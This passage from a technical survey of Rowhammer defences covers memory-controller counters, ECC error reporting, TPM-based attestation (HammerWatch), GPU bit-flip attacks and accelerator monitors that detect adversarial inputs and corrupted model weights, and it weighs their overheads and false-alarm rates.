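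PRAC slows memory even when nobody is attacking it, because every activation takes longer. Estimates of the slowdown all come from simulations and differ widely. Qureshi reports 1.7%, Taneja and Qureshi report 8.4%, and *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports an average of up to 10% for earlier designs. Keeping the counters in a separate part of the chip reduces the delay but can raise energy use by more than 10%.

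### PRAC in products

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added PRAC to DDR5 in April 2024. In July 2025, it listed PRAC among the features of LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory. Google expected upcoming versions of both to support it. LPDDR6 has reached mass production. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT starts LPDDR6 mass production for Xiaomi 18 Fold, claiming global first* that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is supplying the memory for a Xiaomi phone and that CXMT describes this as the first commercial use, though this does not establish that the phone uses PRAC.

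PRAC was still optional in DDR5 when Cojocar and Leong wrote in July 2026. The memory controller must also support it and use different timings, and the standard does not allow PRAC together with directed refresh management, in which the controller identifies the row at risk. DDR5 also has an optional test mode for checking the counters. Replacing old memory will take years. Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud companies have begun to reuse modules from decommissioned servers, so today's DDR5 modules could remain in use for more than a decade.

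### Trackers that share counters

A tracker in the memory controller can work with existing modules, but it needs its own storage on the processor chip. One 8-bit counter for each of the 8 million rows in a large DDR5 rank (a group of chips that work together) would take 8 MB. *ABACuS* (Olgun, Tugrul and colleagues, 2023) reduces the storage needed by letting rows share counters.

Memory controllers spread neighbouring data over several banks, so programs tend to open rows with the same number in many banks at about the same time. ABACuS uses one counter for all of these rows and one bit per bank. When a row opens, ABACuS sets its bank's bit if it is not already set, and otherwise raises the count. A program that opens row 500 once in each of 16 banks therefore doesn't raise the count 16 times. The count tracks the most frequently opened of the 16 rows, and ABACuS refreshes the neighbours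 of all 16 before the count reaches the flip threshold.

With 16 banks and a flip threshold of 1,000, ABACuS needs 2,720 counters instead of 43,520. In simulations of 62 programs, it slowed them by 0.58% on average and 32% in the worst case.

CoMeT shares counters in another way. Woo and Nair (2025), in *DAPPER*, describe a table with four groups of 512 counters. Four hash functions assign each row to one counter in each group, and an activation raises all four. The estimate for a row is the smallest of them:

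estimated count = min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄)

If a row's counters are at 310, 95, 1,200 and 140, the row has had at most 95 activations, because other rows can only have added to its counters. This estimate may be too high but never too low, so CoMeT does not overlook an aggressor, though it may refresh the neighbours of a harmless row.

Such false triggers can be common. In another tracker, Hydra, about 125 rows first share one counter. When that counter reaches 400, Hydra gives each row its own counter, which starts at 400 because the shared counter does not record which rows were activated. If the activations were spread evenly, each row was activated only about three times. Olgun and colleagues found in simulations that roughly half of Hydra's protective refreshes were unnecessary at a flip threshold of 125. An unnecessary refresh takes little time, but a security log full of them would be of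 little use.

Sharing also lets an attacker slow the machine down. Woo and Nair simulated attacks on four trackers at a flip threshold of 500 and measured the effect on other programs.

| Tracker | What is shared | What the attacker provokes | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | a counter for each group of rows, and a small cache for individual counts | extra memory accesses to fetch counts | 61% |
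| START | last-level cache space, used to store counts | extra memory accesses and less cache for programs | 65% |
| ABACuS | a counter for the same row number in all banks | refreshes of every row | 72% |
| CoMeT | counters chosen by hash functions | refreshes of every row | 90% |

CoMeT loses the most performance because it keeps separate counts for only 128 recent aggressor rows. When an attack uses more rows than that, CoMeT refreshes all of the memory so it can safely reset its counters. The refresh takes about 2.4 milliseconds and can happen again a millisecond later, so the memory can be unavailable about 70% of the time.

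An ordinary attack that keeps filling the shared cache with useless data already reduces other programs' performance by about 40%. At a flip threshold of 4,000, closer to that of current memory, the attacks on the trackers reduce it by 46% to 71%. The added harm is therefore smaller today, but still considerable for some designs.

Woo and Nair's tracker, DAPPER-H, assigns rows to groups with secret keys that change in every refresh window. Each row belongs to two groups, each with its own counter, and the tracker acts only when both counters reach their limit. This makes it hard for an attacker to work out which rows share a counter. In simulations, the slowdown under attack fell to 0.9%. The tracker uses 96 KB of storage for 32 GB of memory.

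### What ECC error reports reveal

Error-correcting memory already provides evidence on today's servers. When the memory controller finds an uncorrectable error or repeated correctable ones, it raises a machine-check exception, a hardware signal to the operating system. Herrmann and colleagues explain that Linux records these exceptions through a kernel subsystem called EDAC, usually with the error type and memory address.

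Unlike a PRAC alert, which is meant to come before a bit flips, an ECC report can only come afterwards. The controller compares data with its check bits when it reads them, so a flip in a rarely used page may go unnoticed until a program or a periodic memory scan reads that page. Some combinations of flips cause no report. The error correction inside DDR5 chips can also hide the first flips, so the operating system may receive its first report only after the damage has become more serious.

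The reports are still useful because the attacker's search for weak cells mostly flips single bits, which ECC corrects and can report before the attacker changes anything important. Intel's cryptographic ECC makes it harder to prepare flips that escape detection. According to Cojocar and Leong, it transforms data with a secret key before storing it, so an attacker cannot easily predict how the code will handle a given combination of flips.

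Many ordinary faults produce similar reports. Overheating, bus errors and faults in the processor's caches also raise machine-check exceptions, although the recorded error type can often rule them out. A failing memory cell or stray radiation is harder to distinguish from Rowhammer, because in each case the controller finds a wrong bit in memory. The error addresses help somewhat, since a single bad cell keeps causing errors in the same place, whereas an attacker's search should cause them in many rows. But a failing chip can also do that.

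Herrmann and colleagues cite a rule by Di Dio and colleagues that treats three or more bit flips in a row as a sign of Rowhammer. Another possible rule raises an alarm only when errors occur right beside a row with a PRAC alert. That should exclude many ordinary faults, but it could miss Half-Double, whose most frequently activated row is further from the victim. Microsoft has said that Azure uses monitoring and alerting as an additional defence on top of ECC memory.

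### HammerWatch

HammerWatch (Herrmann et al., March 2026) uses remote attestation to protect the record of an attack from an attacker who gains control of the kernel. It does not try to save the attacked machine, but an outside computer, the verifier, checks each machine's record before other systems exchange sensitive data with that machine. For example, an operator could require this check before sending model weights or encryption keys to a server.

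HammerWatch records PRAC alerts and machine-check exceptions. The log itself is an ordinary file that anyone with kernel access can change. Its protection comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds signing keys and a few special registers called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value to such a register. It can only add a new entry to the existing value:

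PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here m is the new log entry, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can practically find another input that gives the same result.

After each restart, the verifier sends the machine a secret, which the machine adds to the register and then deletes. Call the resulting value P₀. If the machine later records two errors, m₁ and m₂, the register changes as follows:

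P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ m₁)

P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂)

Suppose an attacker takes over the kernel and removes m₁ from the log. The verifier, which knows the secret, calculates H(P₀ ‖ m₂) from the shortened log and detects the deletion because the result differs from P₂. The attacker can't reset the register to P₀ without restarting the machine, so they can't remove old entries undetected, though they can still block new ones.

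Without the secret, the attacker could start from the register's known initial value, calculate a hash for an invented, harmless log, and have the TPM sign it. The secret prevents this because the attacker does not know the chain's starting value.

To check a machine, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The machine briefly stops logging so that the log and the register match. The TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce. The machine then encrypts the log with the verifier's public key and returns it with the signature. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature, decrypts the log and recalculates the chain. An old answer fails because it contains the wrong nonce. The verifier treats a missing answer, or one that takes more than ten seconds, as a sign of compromise.

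The chain protects only entries that reached the TPM before the attacker took control. The prototype reads machine-check exceptions from the Linux system log, so errors enter the chain after a short delay. An attacker who gained control immediately might be able to keep the last error out of the chain. Errors from hours of searching for weak cells would already be recorded, so they are much better evidence than the final bit flip.

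A restart also clears the register. The verifier issues a new secret only after it detects a restart, but an attacker who stayed on the machine through the restart could start again with a clean record. Herrmann and colleagues assume that other security software would find such an attacker.

### The test with 20,000 runs

Herrmann and colleagues tested HammerWatch on 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious runs, and it classified all of them correctly. They give two different limits for its alarm. When they describe the protocol, a machine passes only if it has fewer than three alerts and fewer than three machine-check exceptions. When they describe the test, a run is malicious if it has more than three of either. A machine with exactly three would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

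No false alarms in 10,000 benign runs would normally suggest a false positive rate below about 0.03% per run, but only for runs of the same kind. The researchers generated both the benign and the malicious access patterns themselves because few suitable recordings exist. They simulated the PRAC alerts in Ramulator 2.0, a memory simulator, and created the machine-check exceptions with a tool that injects artificial error reports. The test therefore shows that the protocol collects, protects and evaluates its evidence correctly, but it provides little information about how often real programs would cause the same signals.

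The simulated memory in the HammerWatch test raised an alert after 16 activations of a row. In 20 of the 22 harmless programs that Taneja and Qureshi simulated, the busiest row exceeded 16 activations within one refresh window. The two simulations differ in other ways, but at this setting many ordinary programs would probably cause more than three alerts. Each HammerWatch run was also set to only a million instructions, which a modern processor usually completes in a small part of a refresh window, so a harmless program had little time to reach the limit. Normal programs would stay below a limit of about 1,000 activations much more easily. Manufacturers do not disclose the limits they use.

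The alarm rule also has no time window. HammerWatch keeps adding to its log until the machine restarts, so a server with one harmless memory error a month would fail the check after three or four months. Herrmann and colleagues expect more such errors in data centres and suggest that these may need their own rules. Counting errors per day instead of since the last restart would be a simple improvement, although a patient attacker could then spread the search over a longer time.

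The researchers also considered how the system would respond to other attacks, but did not test them. RowPress would rarely cause PRAC alerts, but its bit flips could still cause machine-check exceptions. An attack designed to defeat ECC would cause alerts during its intensive search. They considered this attack more dangerous if the attacker also spreads the search over many rows, which would cause fewer alerts.

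On current machines, HammerWatch could use its hash chain for ECC reports but not for PRAC alerts, which pass between the memory chip and the memory controller and are not accessible to software. It would therefore detect an attack only after bits had flipped. Reporting the alerts to software would require changing the memory controller.

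## Detection on GPUs and shared AI servers

The detectors described so far monitor a CPU or the memory attached to it. On an AI server, a large model's weights are usually in GPU memory, where GPUHammer and its successors flip bits.

### Why CPU counters miss hammering on a GPU

A program that uses a GPU has two parts. The CPU part copies data to the GPU and starts the calculations. The GPU part then runs by itself, perhaps for minutes, and accesses the GPU's memory through the GPU's own caches and memory controllers, so the CPU counts no cache misses for these requests. The activation counts in the CPU's memory controller don't change either, because they cover only the memory modules attached to the CPU. During an attack, the CPU part can wait for the GPU to finish, as it would when a language model is generating an answer.

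GPUs have their own performance counters, which record quantities such as cache hits, completed instructions and the amount of data read from memory. Total memory traffic would be a poor signal of hammering, because hammering adds little to it. As a rough estimate, if a GPU memory bank can open a row every 46 nanoseconds, as in DDR5, and each activation delivers 64 bytes, hammering one bank at full speed causes about 1.4 GB of traffic per second. That is about 0.2% of the 768 GB per second that the A6000's memory can deliver.

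The counters might be more useful when programs take turns on the GPU, as the attacker and victim did in GPUHammer. During its turn, a hammering program would have very few cache hits and do little computation per memory request, much like an attack loop on a CPU. This is inferred from the CPU results, not measured on a GPU.

Letting users read such counters is also a security risk. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, a 2025 paper by Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, cites an attack that used a processor's performance counters to infer the structure of a neural network. Operators therefore have good reason to let only administrators read the counters, which leaves customers on a shared GPU with little to monitor.

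### Error reports and NVIDIA's guidance

Memory errors are more direct evidence. A GPU with ECC switched on can report corrected and uncorrectable errors, and it records when it replaces a faulty row with a spare one. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, an administrator can check whether ECC is on through either the CPU or the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. The management controller is useful after an attack because it does not depend on the server's operating system, which the attacker may control.

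NVIDIA published its first advice on GPU Rowhammer in July 2025, after GPUHammer. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, the company urged customers to switch on system-level ECC and said the risk varied with the memory device, platform, design and settings. On Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips, this built-in ECC works automatically. Switching on ECC was sound advice at the time because ECC stopped every GPU attack then known.

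In 2026, Lin and colleagues bypassed ECC with GPUThor. NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August, four days before Lin and colleagues published their paper. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing capacity among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. The table compares NVIDIA's recommendations with what the attacks achieved.

| Recommended measure | Effect on known attacks | Remaining gap |
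|---|---|---|
| System-level ECC | corrects single flips and reports most double flips | GPUThor gained root access with ECC on |
| IOMMU isolation | blocks the route to the host that GDDRHammer and GeForge used | GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on |
| Data-centre GPUs | no flips so far on the tested cards with HBM | a stronger attack might still succeed |
| Monitoring of memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows | can reveal the search for weak cells | somebody has to respond in time |
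| Review of GPU sharing and isolation | separates customers from one another | a customer alone on a GPU can still attack the host |

OSG says in its notice that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete solution by itself. It adds that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated attack on the host. Given GPUBreach, it is safer to assume that an IOMMU only limits such attacks.

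The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA advises restricting untrusted workloads. This is difficult on AI servers, which often run downloaded models, software packages from many sources and code written by AI agents. OSG recommends starting with shared machines, GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and systems where users can run any GPU program.

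The researchers advise treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress, and an estimate supports this. On the A6000, GPUThor flipped more than 100,000 bits per GB. Each GB contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes, the unit that the card's ECC appears to protect. If the flips fell at random, about 75 blocks would contain two flips, which the ECC could not correct, so an attacker would cause over 1,000 corrected errors for every uncorrectable one. Weak cells may cluster, which would change the ratio, but the attack should still cause far more errors than occasional radiation does. A failing memory chip could cause a similar rise, but the operator should take the card out of service in that case too.

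CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researchers also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division before publication. The researchers planned to release the attack code on 15 November 2026. They believe a full solution requires stronger error correction, or refresh management and PRAC in GPU memory, all of which need new hardware. A detector could use PRAC's counts only if the GPU reported them to software.

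### SAMURAI

Another approach is to build counters for neural networks into the chip that runs them. SAMURAI, a system Rahaman and colleagues described in 2025, adds an AI Performance Counter to an AI accelerator, a processor designed for neural networks. The counter records the behavior of each layer of the network rather than general events such as cache misses.

Most of its measurements describe a layer's outputs, the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one. (Researchers usually call these numbers activations, but they have nothing to do with opening DRAM rows.) One measurement is sparsity:

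sparsity = number of outputs equal to zero ÷ total number of outputs

If 600 of a layer's 1,000 outputs are zero, its sparsity is 0.6. Another is entropy, which is higher when the outputs are spread more evenly over many values:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. The counter also records the average, highest and lowest outputs of some layers, the number of arithmetic operations and the number of images processed per second. The operator can choose which measurements to record. A control circuit stores the readings in protected memory and sends them to TANTO, a small machine-learning model on the same chip. TANTO stands for Trained Anomaly Inspection Through Trace Observation, but it is a classifier trained on both normal and malicious inputs, not on normal inputs alone.

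The malicious inputs came from DeepFool, an attack that changes an image as little as possible while making the network classify it wrongly. For an image x, DeepFool looks for the smallest change p that alters the network's answer t:

Δ(x) = min ‖p‖, where t(x + p) ≠ t(x)

The altered image usually looks the same to a person. SAMURAI relies on the change appearing in the outputs of the network's internal layers.

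Rahaman and colleagues tested three image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet18 and AlexNet) on three standard datasets of small images. They compared six types of detection model, whose accuracy ranged from 90% to 98%. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, was generally the most accurate, at 96% to 98%.

DeepFool was the only attack used to train and test TANTO, so these results don't show whether it would recognise other attacks. The researchers also present SAMURAI as a defence against unauthorised use of AI chips, but did not test that. A single accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed attacks, so it does not show how many false alarms a busy service would have.

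The paper measures overhead only in time and gives no figures for chip area or power. Monitoring increased the time to process one image from 1.1 to 1.145 seconds in the best case and from 1.4 to 1.765 seconds in the worst, or by about 4% to 26%. The paper gives lower percentages, 3.9% to 20.7%, because it divides the extra time by the total with monitoring. The researchers recorded the measurements with software hooks, functions that run when a layer produces its outputs, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast the proposed hardware would be.

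A DeepFool attack alters a model's input but leaves its weights intact, while a Rowhammer attack can corrupt the weights themselves. Both can alter a layer's outputs, so the same counters might detect both. But if an attacker flips a bit in a page table and then only reads other users' data, the model's outputs do not change, and SAMURAI's layer measurements stay normal.

### Detecting flipped weights

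Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, applied the same kind of counter to flipped weights. The operator first runs the undamaged model and stores typical values for each layer, such as the average, variance and sparsity of its outputs. During use, a classifier compares new readings with the stored values. If it raises an alarm, a second calculation looks for the damaged layers:

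ASI = (1 ÷ k) × Σ |(vⱼ − cⱼ) ÷ (cⱼ + δ)|

ASI stands for Activation Shift Index, vⱼ is the current value of measurement j, cⱼ is its stored value, k is the number of measurements, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a layer's sparsity falls from 0.60 to 0.45 (a 25% change) and its variance rises from 2 to 3 (a 50% change), the index for these two measurements is the average of the two changes, 0.375. BARE-AI flags layers whose index has risen unusually far above its normal level.

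Detection depended strongly on which bits flipped. The figures below are for 32-bit weights.

| Flipped bits | Accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Mantissa flips are the hardest to detect, but they change a weight the least and usually do little damage. With a single random flip, accuracy was 91.3% and the false alarm rate was 4.2%.

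BARE-AI was less reliable on language models, with a detection accuracy of 74% for BERT-Large, 82% for Llama-3.2-1B and 84% for Qwen3-0.6B. Detection accuracy was higher, at 90% to 95%, on a different test in which the Llama and Qwen models used 8-bit weights. All three models are far smaller than those most AI services run. The BERT-Large result is especially weak because the attack had cut the model's own accuracy from 91% to 1.25%. An operator could have found such damage more reliably by asking the model a few questions with known answers.

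A more useful detector would find changes that leave ordinary answers intact, such as a backdoor or the targeted false answers in *TFL*. The reported tests mostly cover attacks that lower accuracy. Some of the tested attacks were designed to keep the counters' readings normal, and BARE-AI detected at least 93.8% of those on two image classifiers. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a different threat, a trojan hidden in machine-learning infrastructure, and reports that SAMURAI-style counters detected it no better than chance.

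BARE-AI can also replace suspicious weights with the layer's average weight. After an attack, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. Llama-3.2-1B improved only from 22% to 27%, well below its original 67.3%. A server can instead restore the weights exactly by reloading them from a clean copy.

Rahaman and colleagues report that detection adds less than 4% to chip area, about 3% to energy use and about 10% to running time. With only 20 counters, the extra time falls to 6.3% and accuracy is 93.6%. However, they measured accuracy with three large classifiers in software and calculated area and energy for a different detector, a much smaller neural network that is supposed to imitate them. They also compared the area with Eyeriss, a small research accelerator, using scaled estimates of its size. One of the most informative measurements in their ranking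 was loss, which normally can't be calculated without the correct answer, and that isn't available when a model is in service.

### AI workloads as normal behaviour

An anomaly detector needs a stable baseline of normal activity, and a server that runs one model should provide one. A typical image classifier performs the same operations in the same order for all inputs of the same size. A language model reads most of its weights for every token it produces. These patterns come from the structure of the models, so a detector could probably learn them quickly.

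A language model's memory traffic is regular but very heavy. Producing 40 tokens a second with 16 GB of weights means reading about 640 GB per second, most of an A6000's memory bandwidth. Hammering at 1.4 GB per second would be indistinguishable from normal variation in that total. However, the attack and the model would differ greatly in how often they activate individual rows. The model reads each weight once or twice in 32 milliseconds, whereas the weakest cell in GPUHammer flipped after about 12,300 activations. Even if the GPU opens a row several times during each pass through the weights, the attack opens its rows many hundreds of times more often.

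The workload on a real server varies more than that of a single model running alone. Prompts differ in length, the server may process several requests together, and reading a prompt uses the hardware differently from writing an answer. On a shared machine, one customer may train a model while another processes video. Each new model or software version can change the normal counter readings, and the operator then has to measure them again or accept more false alarms.

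Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms on CPUs in *Fight Hardware with Hardware*. They built a detector for cache side channels into the Linux kernel and tested it on 156 harmless benchmarks. The false alarms came mainly from programs that start many other processes, data processing and machine learning programs, and scientific programs that use memory heavily. An AI server runs many programs of these kinds.

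There is less evidence for accelerators. BARE-AI's classifier averaged 94.8% accuracy on image datasets or networks not in its training data, so some of what it learned carries over. The BARE-AI paper leaves the effect of harmless input changes to future work, so its results don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms when, for example, chatbot users start asking about a new subject.

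### What hosts and customers can see

In a cloud, the provider runs the host system and customers run virtual machines on it. The provider can read the counters for the whole machine but doesn't know which activity is normal for a customer's program. The customer knows the program but can read at most the counters for their own virtual machine.

Briongos and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the software that manages virtual machines can keep each customer's counts separate, and that all the major products supported this. They gave two reasons why providers might still refuse customers access to the counters. A customer could try to use the counters to spy on others, and software that depends on particular counters may stop working when the provider moves a virtual machine to a different type of processor. They considered neither reason strong enough, since attackers can get similar information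 by measuring how long operations take, and providers can move virtual machines between identical computers.

Even if customers could read the performance counters for their own programs, they could not use them to detect another program's hammering. Customers renting a share of a GPU also depend on the provider to turn on ECC and monitor the errors.

The host's readings can be trusted only while its kernel is uncompromised. Carnà and colleagues explicitly assume that no attacker has changed the kernel or the data it collects, but several of the GPU attacks end with root access to the host. A hash chain like HammerWatch's would preserve entries from before the takeover, but sending error reports to another computer as they occur would be a simpler way to preserve them. BARE-AI keeps its data on the accelerator chip in memory that Rowhammer does not affect, but it still relies on trusted firmware,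 the low-level software that configures the chip.

Confidential computing also limits what the host can observe. It protects a virtual machine's data even from the provider, so a strict design also has to hide detailed performance counts, which could reveal what the virtual machine is calculating. The provider could still monitor totals for the physical machine, such as memory errors and row activations. These might reveal an attack in progress without identifying the customer responsible.

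### Responding to an alarm

Carnà and colleagues expect their detector to be wrong sometimes, so they never stop a program because of an alarm. The detector keeps a score for each process, adding one point when a measurement period looks like an attack and subtracting one when it doesn't. The process becomes a suspect when its score reaches a limit. A limit of one produced many false alarms, and on one processor the detector flagged more than half of the harmless programs. A high enough limit made false alarms negligible, and the detector still found all 100 test programs containing a hidden side-channel attack.

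The higher limit delays detection. The shortest measurement period is about a million clock cycles, or 0.35 milliseconds at 3 GHz. A process that looks like an attack in every period takes 35 milliseconds to reach a limit of 100, and one that does so in 80% of periods takes about 58 milliseconds. In another test, attackers could read more of a 256-byte secret before detection when the limit was higher. A 35-millisecond delay would also be longer than a DDR5 refresh window, although an attacker's search for weak cells lasts much longer than that.

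When the detector suspects a process, the kernel can empty the last-level cache each time before that process runs, so that no other program's data is left there. It can also move the process to a core that does not share a cache with the victim, or switch on protections against attacks such as Spectre for that process alone. Some of these protections can slow programs by 30% to 50% when they are always on. Using them only for suspected processes reduced the slowdown by up to 95%. Any process started by a suspected process is also treated as suspect, so an attacker cannot escape suspicion by starting a new copy of the program. The prototype needs more counters than each thread has when two share a core, so it runs with multithreading switched off. Many cloud providers would be reluctant to give up that capacity.

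Carnà and colleagues planned to extend the detector to Rowhammer, but its responses to an attack would have to change. The table compares the possible responses, based on how the two kinds of attack work.

| Response | Cache side channel | Rowhammer on a CPU | Harm after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the cache | removes the data the attacker wants to observe | no help, since hammering already avoids the cache | the program has to reload its data |
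| Move to another core | helps if the cores do not share a cache | no help, since all cores use the same memory | slower memory access for some programs |
| Slow the program | reduces how much the attacker learns per second | works only if the program becomes extremely slow | the job takes longer |
| Stop the program | ends the attack | ends the attack, but existing flips remain | the customer loses work |
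| Move the victim to another machine | ends the attack unless the attacker follows | protects the victim, but existing flips may move with it | a short interruption |

DDR5 allows about 620,000 activations of one bank in a refresh window, and a double-sided attack on the most vulnerable chips needs 9,600. A program that hammers at full speed would have to run about 65 times slower to fall below that number. Halving its share of processor time would therefore not protect chips that lack other defences.

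Emptying the CPU's cache or moving the CPU part of the program does not affect hammering on a GPU. The practical choices are to stop the GPU program, give the suspect a separate card, or take the card out of service. Stopping a training job by mistake can waste hours of work, so an operator might first save the job's progress and stop placing other customers on the card. A rise in corrected errors leaves time for this, because GPUThor needed about four days of preparation with ECC on. After an uncorrectable error, the attacker may need only the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops the program, so the operator should also treat the host as compromised. In either case, the safest way to restore the model is to load its weights and software from a clean copy onto a different machine.
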